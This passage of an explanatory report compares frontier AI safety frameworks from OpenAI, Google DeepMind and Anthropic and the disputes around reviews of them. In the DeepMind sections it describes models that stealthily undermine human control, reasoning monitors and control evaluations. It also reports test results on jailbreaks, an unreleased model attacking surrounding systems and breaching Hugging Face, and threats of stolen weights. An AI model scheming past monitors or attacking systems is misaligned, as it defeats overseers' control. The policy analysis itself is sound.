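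- its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's, and it shares information to prove this.

Stein-Perlman called the section good. He didn't trust OpenAI to stay safer than the competitor, but he thought a promise to show evidence was better than no promise. He also thought the section could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. In any case, he doubted that the framework was strong enough to constrain the company.

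Goldman and Kahn reported a much more hostile reaction. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI critic Gary Marcus described a race to the bottom. They were responding to a line in OpenAI's announcement, "we may adjust our requirements", which is less reassuring without the three conditions.

The article also overstated the change to OpenAI's release policy. It reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with precautions. But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a highly capable model could already qualify for release if its safeguards were good enough. Mowshowitz therefore concluded that the new policy on High models was "not a functional change".

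The worry about a race is still reasonable. Suppose we could rate safeguards from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a competitor at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and remain more protective, provided the overall risk didn't rise much. If another competitor later released a model at 1, OpenAI might be able to drop again. The third condition requires OpenAI to stay above the least careful company, but still allows it to lower its safeguards as that company's level falls.

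Mowshowitz accepted the basic idea with reservations. He liked the public acknowledgement and wanted OpenAI to name the other company. He also worried that two companies might each claim to be the safer one, and suggested that a trusted third party compare them.

Under a related passage that neither reviewer mentioned, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether any model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't clearly apply to this ordinary judgment, so other companies' behaviour could affect what counts as "sufficient" without any public announcement.

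### The first Critical model

In April 2025 Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI hadn't specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Its default was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

He thought the Critical cyber threshold sounded extremely high. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. The 2023 version of the first test required success across "all software projects", so OpenAI had made the threshold easier to reach and the policy stricter.

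Less than seventeen months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. These steps were also a response to an incident in July, when another unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

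OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. It initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the designation from a company briefing, so it doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI released the model two days later.

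Whether this complied with the framework depends on what counts as specifying a Critical standard. OpenAI didn't halt development completely, since some work on Astra continued in August. It could argue that its stricter requirements were the missing standard and that they were in place before it reached a firm conclusion. In the September announcement, it also described what the safeguards had to do, such as robustly preventing attackers from using the model and rapidly containing harmful actions by the model. But it doesn't seem to have updated the framework first, as it had expected to. Because it had written "we expect" rather than "we will", it didn't clearly break a commitment.

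The events support Stein-Perlman's complaint about assurance. OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same phrase he had criticised for High models. It published evidence that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection were meant to catch what the model didn't refuse. In tests designed to elicit attacks on surrounding systems instead of work on the assigned task, Sol attempted attacks 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI hadn't published a required score in advance, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% was comfortably enough or whether 80% would also have passed.

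OpenAI also disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It released the model anyway, citing better results on alignment. A framework with a stated level of assurance would have shown how OpenAI was supposed to weigh these two findings.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out new practices, including safety cases, a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and frontier training without live internet access. The company was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite the framework, but the new version doesn't seem to have appeared by November, so the April 2025 text was probably still in force.

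## What did it conclude about Google DeepMind's framework and its revisions?

Stein-Perlman thought the first version of the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) was weak and unambitious, mainly because Google DeepMind committed to almost nothing in it. He wrote a short, mixed review of version 2.0. He doesn't seem to have published an assessment of version 3.0, which came out in the last month of his project.

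### The review of version 1.0

Google DeepMind published the framework on 17 May 2024. In a short first post, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Stein-Perlman wondered whether it deserved to be called a responsible scaling policy. His full review, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), followed almost immediately and pointed out that the document often uses the word "aim" but never uses "commit".

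Version 1.0 had seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. One was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Google DeepMind would write a response plan once its "early warning evaluations" showed that a model was approaching a CCL.

His first complaint was that Google DeepMind did not commit to how often it would test its models. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote only that it was "aiming" to evaluate them at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress.

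The planned safety buffer could also be thin. According to Stein-Perlman's summary, the tests should flag a model while it still needs at least six times as much effective compute to reach a CCL. If the buffer is exactly sixfold and tests occur at every sixfold increase, a model that narrowly avoids being flagged at one test could be right at the CCL by the next (6 ÷ 6 = 1). With the same buffer, Anthropic's fourfold interval left a margin of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4).

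His second complaint was that the framework didn't tie safeguards to test results. Google DeepMind described five levels of security and four levels of protection against misuse, but it didn't assign any of them to a CCL. The numbering made this easy to miss, because "level 1" safeguards didn't correspond to "level 1" capabilities. If a model reached a biosecurity CCL, readers still wouldn't know what the company would do about it. Stein-Perlman concluded that, apart from the tests, the framework was too imprecise to commit to.

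The testing plans seemed reasonable to him, and he thought the CCLs captured the right dimensions of each danger. The thresholds felt high, and he thought six of the seven abilities would be "a Really Big Deal", but he said nobody could call the thresholds too high without knowing the safeguards. A high threshold is less worrying if the company already protects its models well before they reach it.

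Stein-Perlman guessed that Google DeepMind had rushed the document out before the AI summit in Seoul. He had heard that its safety team had better and more detailed plans, and hoped they were unpublished because they needed polishing, not because the company's leaders had vetoed them. In a later comment on a different Google DeepMind paper, he wrote that getting leaders to accept moderately burdensome measures was a bigger obstacle there than the quality of the safety team's plans. He thought the same about Anthropic.

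### Who agreed, and how Google DeepMind's staff replied

One commenter on the review had read the framework independently and reached the same conclusion. A month later, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) that the framework was weak and unambitious, writing that "we have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans". He still thought any framework was far better than none, because people can criticise a plan only once they know what it is.

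The thresholds alarmed Mowshowitz more. He called the autonomy threshold, at which a model can acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself, "a five alarm fire". He also disliked the plan to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, because that corresponds to a model about 2.5 times as large.

A Google DeepMind employee replied in the comments on *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*. He is called Rohin in the thread, so he was presumably Rohin Shah, whom Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists among the developers of version 2.0. He clarified that "deployment" meant external deployment unless stated otherwise, and that the three-month interval also applied to models already in use. Stein-Perlman added both clarifications to his review.

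Stein-Perlman had been disappointed that the company put its current security practices at level 0 of 4, because everyone told him that Google had great security. The employee replied that Google already took some stricter measures that the framework didn't list, including a programme against insider threats.

He also defended the lack of commitments. The company preferred to try the framework first because the science was at an early stage, and it was already running tests without having promised to. He was glad that Google's leaders thought carefully about which commitments they were willing to make.

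This is a reasonable defence, since a company that promises only what it is sure to do is less likely to break its word. But it also means DeepMind chose not to make the missing commitments, and outsiders had nothing to hold it to while it experimented. Stein-Perlman had already written in the review that talking about plans was helpful but didn't deserve much credit.

### Tracking a policy without commitments

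Changes to a policy this vague are hard to track. If a company promises to test its models every three months and later changes this to six, critics can quote the old clause and call the new one weaker. A second company that says only that it aims to test "regularly" can go from testing every month to testing once a year without changing its policy. A list of weakened commitments would make the second company look steadier, although it promised less.

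In version 2.0 of the FSF, Google DeepMind replaced its two testing intervals with an intention to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". This removed more detail than Anthropic's move from three months to six, but it didn't weaken a commitment, because the intervals had only ever been an aim.

Google DeepMind removed a more important sentence in stages. In version 1.0, it wrote that if a model passed the warning tests before adequate safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take additional steps such as running more precise tests. The purpose was to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that no such model was released without appropriate protection against misuse.

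Mowshowitz read this as a promise to halt. That slightly overstates it, because the company could choose the additional steps instead. But the sentence is the closest thing to a commitment in version 1.0, and Stein-Perlman didn't mention it in his review. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 has no such sentence, although it still requires internal approval before the external release of a model that has reached a CCL.

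Anyone tracking such a policy therefore has to record aims and descriptions as well as promises, and label which is which. Some aims are specific enough to check. For example, Google DeepMind aimed to implement version 1.0 by early 2025. In February 2025 it said it had done so when evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0, and in the same announcement it replaced the framework.

A reader raised a related concern about *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, which had called Anthropic's policy promising and OpenAI's unpromising. The reader thought this might reward Anthropic for leaving its ASL-4 commitments blank and penalise OpenAI for making its best guess about the hardest dangers. Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic's ASL-3 was reasonable and that OpenAI's thresholds weren't. He also gave Anthropic credit for admitting the gap, though he thought the admission was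 useful for predicting its future policy and not for judging its current commitments.

### What he wrote about versions 2.0 and 3.0

In a short forum note on version 2.0, Stein-Perlman wrote that Google DeepMind now recommended a security level for some capabilities, but he thought the levels were low. He liked that the framework discussed deceptive alignment, meaning AI systems that deliberately undermine human control, and ways to control such systems. He called the framework "not very commitment-y" and quoted its sentence about intending to evaluate models regularly.

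No comparable note on version 3.0 has turned up on the blog or the forum, and no FSF entry survives from the commitments page. He also doesn't seem to have checked which of his 2024 complaints the company had addressed. The table does this using the texts of the three versions, so the verdicts in its last column aren't his.

| Complaint of 2024 | FSF 1.0 | FSF 2.0 | FSF 3.0 | Answered by 3.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
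| No binding wording | Aims | Intentions, plus approval before general release | Approval before any external release, with flexible criteria | Partly |
| Safeguards not tied to thresholds | No link | Security level and approval process for each misuse CCL | The same, extended to misalignment in AI research | Mostly |
| Weak security | Five levels, none assigned | RAND levels 2 to 4, as recommendations | The same levels, with a broader exception | Partly |
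| Little on misalignment | Future work | Two exploratory CCLs | Those CCLs "illustrative only", but new rules for AI research | Partly |
| Internal use | Mostly outside the framework | Some monitoring | Approval before large-scale internal use, for AI research CCLs | Partly |
| No outside review | "Exploring" it | Optional | Optional | No |

### Binding wording and safeguards

The biggest improvement in version 2.0 was a fixed procedure for models that reach a misuse CCL. Google DeepMind develops safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case, and general release "takes place only after" an internal governance body finds the case adequate. The company based this procedure on the second of its old levels of protection against misuse and applied it to every misuse CCL. That addresses much of the complaint that the test results had no consequences.

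The procedure covered only releases without significant restrictions on users or uses, so Google DeepMind could skip it for a limited release. In version 3.0, the company extended the procedure to external deployments in general. It also dropped a sentence saying that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar protocols.

Versions 2.0 and 3.0 are both vague about how good the safeguards must be. The old second level required safeguards meant to keep incidents "below a prespecified amount", and allowed release only after the safeguards had met a target in testing. Version 2.0 has no such number and calls for risks to be "minimised to an appropriate level". In version 3.0 the risk must be "acceptable". OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is vague in the same way.

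Version 3.0 does include a section on acceptable risk, but it introduces the conditions for models that have reached a critical capability level (CCL) with "if, for example", so Google DeepMind could accept a model on grounds that aren't listed. One listed consideration is whether other companies' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

### The thresholds

Stein-Perlman had also complained that Google DeepMind didn't explain how it would turn the CCLs into tests. The later definitions are in some ways harder to measure. The lower threshold for AI research was originally a model that could speed up algorithmic progress, for example by a factor of three. It later became a model that could speed up AI progress overall, for example by a factor of two. In version 3.0, progress only has to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

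The first change probably made little difference. Under Anthropic's estimates of what drives progress, tripling the rate of algorithmic improvement alone would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. Also tripling the rate of improvements made after the main training would raise this to about 2.2 times. The second change matters more because it removed the number.

In its definition of the threshold for accelerating AI development, Google DeepMind also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used". Read literally, the new definition applies only after a model has been used to accelerate development. The company still sets warning levels below its CCLs and asks whether a model "will meet" one, so it doesn't have to wait until then. But the old definition gave a clearer reason to act early.

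The list of dangers grew in other areas. Mowshowitz had noticed that version 1.0 left out persuasion and covered biological weapons but not chemical, nuclear or radiological ones. Version 2.0 added those three. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that version 3.0 added a CCL for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had moved persuasion outside its own framework. Version 3.1 added lower levels to catch less extreme risks sooner.

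### Security levels

Stein-Perlman was right that the recommended security levels were low, at least by the standard of version 1.0. In that version, the first step above current practice corresponded to roughly level 3.5 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights, and the highest step to level 5. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for weapons and cyber attacks, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that can fully automate it. The comparison is rough because version 1.0 came out before RAND's final report. Version 1.0 also didn't assign a level to any CCL, so there was no earlier recommendation for the company to lower.

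For weapons, Google DeepMind's reason was that the people the model would help most have few resources and are unlikely to steal it. But someone else could steal the model, and it could then spread to those people, as Greenblatt argued about Anthropic's security standard. Google DeepMind itself wrote that a leak of the weights could be highly damaging.

Google DeepMind argued that defences against cyber attacks may improve along with the models and that stricter security would slow innovation. In version 3.0, it acknowledged that well-resourced states might want a model capable of such attacks but kept the recommended security level at 2.

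Version 3.0 also made it easier to go below the recommended security level. Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind could do this if, for example, its model was no more capable than widely available models that hadn't demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Under version 3.0, the comparable models only need to have weaker security. If a competitor protected a similar model at level 1, Google DeepMind could decide that level 1 was adequate for its own. Unlike OpenAI, it wouldn't have to acknowledge this publicly.

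### Misalignment

Version 1.0 mentioned misalignment only under future work. The employee who replied to Stein-Perlman confirmed that the framework covered only misuse, because the company expected misuse risks to appear first.

Version 2.0 added two CCLs for instrumental reasoning, here meaning a model's ability to understand its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. At the first level, Google DeepMind would use an automated monitor to look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. The company would check the monitor with a control evaluation, in which testers try to get harmful actions past the safeguards. A model reaches the second level when monitoring is no longer good enough, and the company had no safeguard for that level.

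In the same version, Google DeepMind removed the autonomy CCL that had alarmed Mowshowitz, explaining that the misalignment section now covered most of the advanced risk. In version 3.0, it called that section "illustrative only" and gave its CCLs no criteria for acceptable risk. Over two revisions, a model's ability to sustain copies of itself had therefore gone from a full threshold to an illustration, which a reader who compared only versions 2.0 and 3.0 would miss.

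Version 3.0 partly makes up for the loss with its rules on AI research. If a model reaches one of the CCLs for accelerating or automating research, the safety case has to cover misalignment as well as misuse, and the safeguards may include monitoring and limits on what the model can access. Flynn and colleagues presented this as an expansion of the framework, and for those models it was. But a model could be good at hiding its actions without being good enough at AI research to reach either CCL, and the firmer rules wouldn't apply to it.

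### Internal use

Two weeks before version 1.0 came out, Stein-Perlman sent a senior Google DeepMind employee advice on writing such policies. His first recommendation was to make clear how the commitments applied to models used inside the company, and he was frustrated that the framework didn't do this. The reply about external deployment clarified what the framework meant but didn't resolve his main worry, that a model might scheme or escape while the company used it for AI development.

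Version 3.0 improved most on internal deployment. For models that reach an AI research CCL, Google DeepMind now requires an approved safety case before large-scale internal deployment as well as before external release. It doesn't define "large-scale", so a team could use such a model for some time before the rule applied. Google DeepMind can also develop the model further without these deployment safeguards, and internal use of a model that has reached only a weapons or cyber CCL is still exempt.

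### Outside review

Google DeepMind's position on outside review barely changed across the three versions of its framework. In 2024 it was exploring how to involve independent third parties. In version 2.0 it wrote that it "may use" external evaluators, and in version 3.0 that it "may engage" outsiders, including governments, where appropriate. None of the three versions requires it to show its tests to outsiders.

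The framework's disclosure commitments changed only slightly. Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, the company will "aim" to share information with governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public. Neither version commits the company to publishing test results or announcing that a model has reached a threshold. Stein-Perlman had found both commitments missing in 2024, although the company was already publishing some results voluntarily.

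Internal accountability became less transparent in one respect. Version 2.0 names three councils that might approve a response plan, while version 3.0 refers only to "appropriate" governance bodies. But Google DeepMind also promised to update the framework at least once a year and to assess whether it had followed the framework. Its own governance bodies review that assessment, and the company didn't promise to publish it.

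## Which of its judgments were disputed, and which did it correct?

Stein-Perlman made one serious error about Anthropic's policy and withdrew it after a reader checked the text. He also changed his mind about the company's new security standard. Two other disputes, over outside audits and over theft by cloud providers, never ended in agreement.

### The autonomy threshold

The error concerned the autonomous replication threshold in RSP 1.0, under which success on half of a set of tasks would trigger ASL-3 safeguards. In its later report on tests of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic used the same 50% score but called it a "yellow line", meaning a score above which it could no longer rule out that a model had the dangerous ability. A yellow line should be lower than the "red line", which was the ability itself, so that testers get a warning.

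Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic had quietly turned its threshold into a mere warning. On his reading, any model that scored 50% was an ASL-3 model, and Anthropic had no right to decide afterwards whether it was really dangerous. If the company thought the threshold was too low, he argued, it should have raised it formally. He first made this charge in a forum note before RSP 2.0 came out, and said there that nobody had contradicted him yet.

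He repeated the criticism more harshly in a footnote to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. He wrote that he would have called Anthropic's description a lie, except that the employees he had explained the problem to "seemed to genuinely not understand it". He added that no model had crossed the threshold and that the underlying issue wasn't huge.

An Anthropic employee answered in the comments that this was only a difference in terminology, because crossing the yellow line should trigger the next safety level. Stein-Perlman didn't accept this. The employee then raised the separate question of which tasks the 50% referred to, which turned out to be the important issue.

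RSP 1.0 is ambiguous about whether the tasks in its definition of ASL-3 were fixed. In the definition, Anthropic referred to "the tasks listed in" an appendix, which had five tasks. This suggests a fixed list, and other readers took it that way. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, quotes the boundary as half or more of "the tasks described below". But in the appendix, Anthropic called the five tasks "examples" and "placeholders" and expected to change them substantially. It wanted to use simpler steps towards replication in the real world instead, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours.

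If the list was fixed, performance on the five tasks determined whether a model had reached the threshold, and Anthropic needed to amend its policy to replace them. If the threshold referred to a kind of task, Anthropic could choose new ones, and a score on the original five was only evidence of how the model would do on other tasks of that kind.

A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reviewed the passages and concluded that the employee was basically right. The threshold was success on more than half of all tasks of this kind, while the yellow line in the report was a score on five particular tasks, so Anthropic had never claimed that its threshold was only a warning.

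Stein-Perlman replied, "Mea culpa. Sorry." He marked his earlier comment as no longer endorsed and removed the criticism from the post's main text, but kept it in the footnote for reference. He also corrected the older forum note, and later wrote that he thought he had corrected the claim everywhere he had made it publicly.

The commenter seems right about the text, since "placeholders" are hard to read as a binding list. But RSP 1.0 was poorly drafted. Anthropic acknowledged that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its latest tests, although "an ambiguity" in the policy could be read as requiring a policy change first. Stein-Perlman had relied on the definition and missed the qualification in the appendix. His shortened quotation of OpenAI's promise of audits also left out a qualification, and both mistakes made the companies' old promises look firmer than they were.

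One part of the complaint survived. A yellow line is useful only if a model crosses it before the red line, and the commenter doubted that this one worked. With five tasks, a score of 50% means solving at least three. Suppose a model can solve 60% of all tasks of the relevant kind, so that it is already over the red line. If Anthropic had picked its five tasks at random, the chance that this model would solve two or fewer is

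0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ ≈ 0.32.

The warning would fail almost a third of the time for a model already past the point it was supposed to warn about. Even for a model that can solve 70% of such tasks, it would fail about 16% of the time.

Anthropic counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, and the commenter wondered whether this was meant to make the test cautious. The rule does make tasks easier to pass, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But the boundary that IAPS quotes includes the same rule, so the rule lowers both the yellow line and the boundary and adds no gap between them. The other possibility was that Anthropic had come to think its five tasks were unusually easy for their kind. The yellow line might have worked in that case, but Anthropic hadn't mentioned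 this in its report.

Anthropic's threshold wouldn't have been any better under Stein-Perlman's reading either. If a company defines an ability as a score on five tests, a model that scores low because the testers failed to draw out what it can do is, by definition, below the threshold.

### The ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic rewrote the ASL-3 security standard in RSP 2.0, and a commenter asked Stein-Perlman whether the company had kept its original commitments. He answered by quoting the old and new standards in full, which he rarely did. These are the main differences:

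| | RSP 1.0 | RSP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Non-state attackers, with some defence against states | Seven groups in scope, including criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate espionage teams |
| Attackers out of scope | Not specified | States that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with similar abilities |
| Access to weights | Central storage, and managed interfaces instead of direct downloads | Strong access controls, expected to include encryption and minimal access |
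| Employees | Sensitive actions need more than one person | Controls against most insider risk |
| Staffing | Funding for "substantial capacity" | Roughly 5–10% of employees in security and related work |
| Testing | A dedicated team of attackers with access to designs and code | Plans for audits, expected to include attacks by independent experts |
| Partners' data centres | Secure design for cloud networks | Anthropic documents how models there meet the standard |

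He first complained that the new standard only listed security themes and was "just too vague for me to feel good about". He also noticed that the staffing figure was easy to meet. Anthropic had said in May 2024 that about 8% of its employees already worked in security-adjacent areas, so it could meet it without increasing that share.

The contrast was less sharp than he suggested. Anthropic had introduced the old list with the words "We commit to the following security themes" and described it as a high-level preview of a fuller list. Some items, such as the rule about direct downloads, were specific, but others, such as hardening hardware against attacks, were about as vague as anything in RSP 2.0.

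Stein-Perlman dropped this complaint after a commenter pointed out that the new text was more specific about which attackers Anthropic had to keep out and how it would check its defences. The commenter still thought the standard would fail the LeCun test, but for a different reason, which was that it gave little guidance on auditing. Stein-Perlman left his original verdict in place and added a note below it saying he no longer wanted companies to specify particular measures in advance.

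This was a reasonable change of mind, though a promise without fixed measures is harder for outsiders to check. Under the old standard, an employee who saw a colleague download the weights directly would have known that something was wrong. Now only someone with detailed knowledge of Anthropic's security could judge whether it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", which is why he still wanted external auditing.

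### Whether anyone could do the audits

In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee objected that no third party could currently perform the kind of audit Stein-Perlman wanted, and that METR had disclaimed the role. Anthropic had committed to asking external experts for feedback on its reports about capabilities and safeguards, and it was funding new evaluators. The employee therefore called strong auditing "a fabricated option" and argued that its absence from the policy didn't show a lack of ambition.

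Stein-Perlman read METR's statement differently. He answered that METR had been excited about trying to audit companies, but had done its earlier work under a non-disclosure agreement and without enough access for a proper evaluation. He said Anthropic could promise to share its models with METR before release, give it better access and let it publish its findings. He didn't know whether this would turn out well, but he thought the company could try much harder. He added that an auditor could examine the company's security as well as its models.

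Someone writing on METR's behalf then partly agreed with each of them. The writer said METR was short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations of every leading company at short notice. It also didn't want to discourage competitors or give the false impression that it officially oversaw companies. But METR considered the companies' willingness to share access and information a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise. The writer added that it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic would love more outside oversight but that nobody could provide anything useful.

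METR had an interest in more access, but it was also the organisation the Anthropic employee had used as an example, and it knew its own capacity. It proposed several less demanding forms of oversight, including reviews of a draft policy or testing plan and a METR employee working inside the company to observe its procedures. If a company had a formal agreement but METR lacked the staff to run an evaluation, METR expected both to want to say publicly that the failure was METR's.

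This undermines the claim that Anthropic had nothing to promise. It could have committed to giving a qualified auditor access whenever one was available, and a shortage of auditors wouldn't have broken that commitment. The employee was right, though, that in October 2024 nobody could do full audits of all the companies on demand. Anthropic later covered the subject in more detail in RSP 3.4, which has a section on external review with separate parts on selecting reviewers, their timing and access, and what a review contains.

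### Theft by a cloud provider

The new list of attackers led to another dispute a year later. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres and sell access to it, so copies of the weights are on machines that Anthropic doesn't own. Stein-Perlman raised the problem in a forum note around September 2025, as he was winding down the site. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, developed it that November. In Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the argument has four steps:

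- Anthropic promised that its ASL-3 models would be highly protected against most attackers, and it listed corporate espionage teams among them.
- With a senior executive's backing, such a team at a cloud provider could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering access logs.
- A competent team with that access could probably extract the weights.
- Anthropic therefore probably wasn't keeping its promise.

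Habryka cared about whether the policy meant anything. He didn't think the arrangement was especially reckless. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, but only about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to everywhere it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. Habryka asked whether those protections covered theft backed by a provider's own executives. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that RSP 2.2 had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Greenblatt (2025) had criticised that change for other reasons in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*.

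Another Anthropic employee, whom Habryka calls Holden, also said this kind of theft was out of scope. At current capability levels, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he doubted these companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

The dispute then depended on the meaning of "insider". Habryka thought it meant Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. Holden cited an official American definition that seemed to support a broader meaning, including people outside the company with authorised access. Habryka replied that, as he understood it, Anthropic's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the readers he had consulted expected 50 to 100. He said Stein-Perlman was among those who agreed with him that a rival company's chief executive was not an insider.

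The wording creates a problem for Anthropic on either reading. If sophisticated insiders include everyone who can access the "systems that process model weights", executives at the cloud providers are excluded, but so is a very large group of people whom few readers would expect to be excluded. Holden said he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the footnote in RSP 2.2 was worded as it was. On that narrower reading, an executive who can access the machines but isn't authorised to see the weights is not excluded, so Habryka's charge applies again.

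Habryka had the more natural reading, because Anthropic listed "internal employees" in the standard and dealt separately with partners' data centres. But he conceded that the company's position was "not wholly inconsistent". He also couldn't show that a theft would succeed, since neither Anthropic nor its partners had published enough about their defences. Another commenter pointed out that the partners also handle classified work for the US government and might have good protection against their own staff. Habryka replied that Claude seemed to be running in ordinary data centres, without the precautions used for classified work.

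Holden promised to press for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy. Contrary to the usual criticism, he now doubted that the RSP should contain so much detail, because it is hard to know in advance which details will matter. Habryka thought a policy could be less detailed and still avoid this kind of ambiguity.

### Criticisms of the project as a whole

The broadest objections came when the site launched in 2024, and most were about the scorecard. They also matter for the policy reviews, because Stein-Perlman wrote both from the same sources and with the same priorities.

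Some disputes were about the site having a single judge. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman largely accepted this limitation. He wrote that a version designed to win public attention would need criteria that more people agreed with, the support of a credible organisation, and recognised experts to score the companies, ideally by a set process. A later visitor complained that the site gave no information about his credentials and no strong reason to trust it. When a reader asked for a way to change the weights, Stein-Perlman published the scores as a spreadsheet, which also showed that the site had been rounding some totals down.

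Dan H, a commenter on LessWrong, made the most detailed criticism. He thought Stein-Perlman cared far more about AI systems escaping human control than about biological weapons, and should have said so at the top of the site. He argued that several criteria rewarded the same kind of research more than once, and that companies got too many points for voluntary promises they could easily break. He called the result "too quirky" to put social pressure on anyone.

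Stein-Perlman thanked him, said he disagreed with some of the facts, and offered to consider writing a full defence if readers wanted one. He still gave preventing scheming more weight than preventing misuse in the 2025 scorecard, but the two were now separate categories with published weights, so readers could at least see the emphasis.

Stein-Perlman conceded more to another commenter, who had found a contradiction in the deployment criteria. They seemed to allow a company to do well by assessing risks carefully, but they also required safeguards that can't be enforced once anyone can download the model. He agreed that the criteria were flawed. He thought a company should also get credit for showing that it was ready to add a safeguard when its models became dangerous enough, and admitted that parts of the site contradicted this.

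Stein-Perlman's reliance on public documents caused a different kind of disagreement. He had explained how little computing power OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team guaranteed. Dan H replied in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that he had heard employees outside the team complain that the team had too much. Both could be right, since a company can give a team more than the minimum it promised. Stein-Perlman had already allowed for private information.

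Stein-Perlman applied the same caution to claims in a company's favour. A reader suggested giving Google DeepMind credit because, according to Politico, it alone had given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to a model before release. Stein-Perlman replied that the institute seemed to have tested only a version with safety training and filters in place, which limited what the institute could learn. He also suspected that Politico was wrong to report that the companies had promised such access.

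He was also suspected of judging companies by who worked there. Dan H objected that the site credited few companies with alignment research, although Meta had published dozens of papers that it described as such. He thought credit shouldn't depend on whether the work came from people in effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety research.

Stein-Perlman trusted some companies more than others. He expected Anthropic to behave better than its policy required, and OpenAI's leaders to do what they wanted regardless of their policy. This may have affected his reviews. He accepted Anthropic's decision to promise secure models without naming the measures, but thought OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risks meant almost nothing. Trust needn't explain the whole difference, since Anthropic had at least listed the attackers it would defend against. His most serious false accusation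 was also against Anthropic, which is some evidence against a bias in its favour.

Linch, another commenter on the launch post, thought the companies' incentives might matter more than their conduct. Stein-Perlman had rated Anthropic and OpenAI the least bad for their conduct, but both companies' success depended on AI. Google DeepMind's employees held shares in its parent company, Alphabet, whose value depended on much besides AI, at least in the short term. Stein-Perlman doesn't seem to have replied.

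## How do its verdicts compare with those reached by other methods?

Other reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses as Stein-Perlman, but they sometimes disagreed with him and with each other about whether a revision had weakened a policy. Some scored policies against a fixed list of criteria, some compared companies, and some read a single revision closely. RSP 2.0 is the best case for comparing these methods because several people judged that revision.

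### SaferAI on RSP 2.0

SaferAI called RSP 2.0 a step backwards and reportedly cut Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. It explained how it had built the rating in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. A company could get anything from 0 (no risk management) to 5 (strong risk management) on three dimensions:

- risk identification, meaning whether the company looks systematically for ways its models could do harm, including unfamiliar ones;
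- risk tolerance and analysis, meaning whether it states how much risk it accepts and derives its thresholds and safeguards from that;
- risk mitigation, meaning whether it has clear plans for safeguards and evidence that they would be enough.

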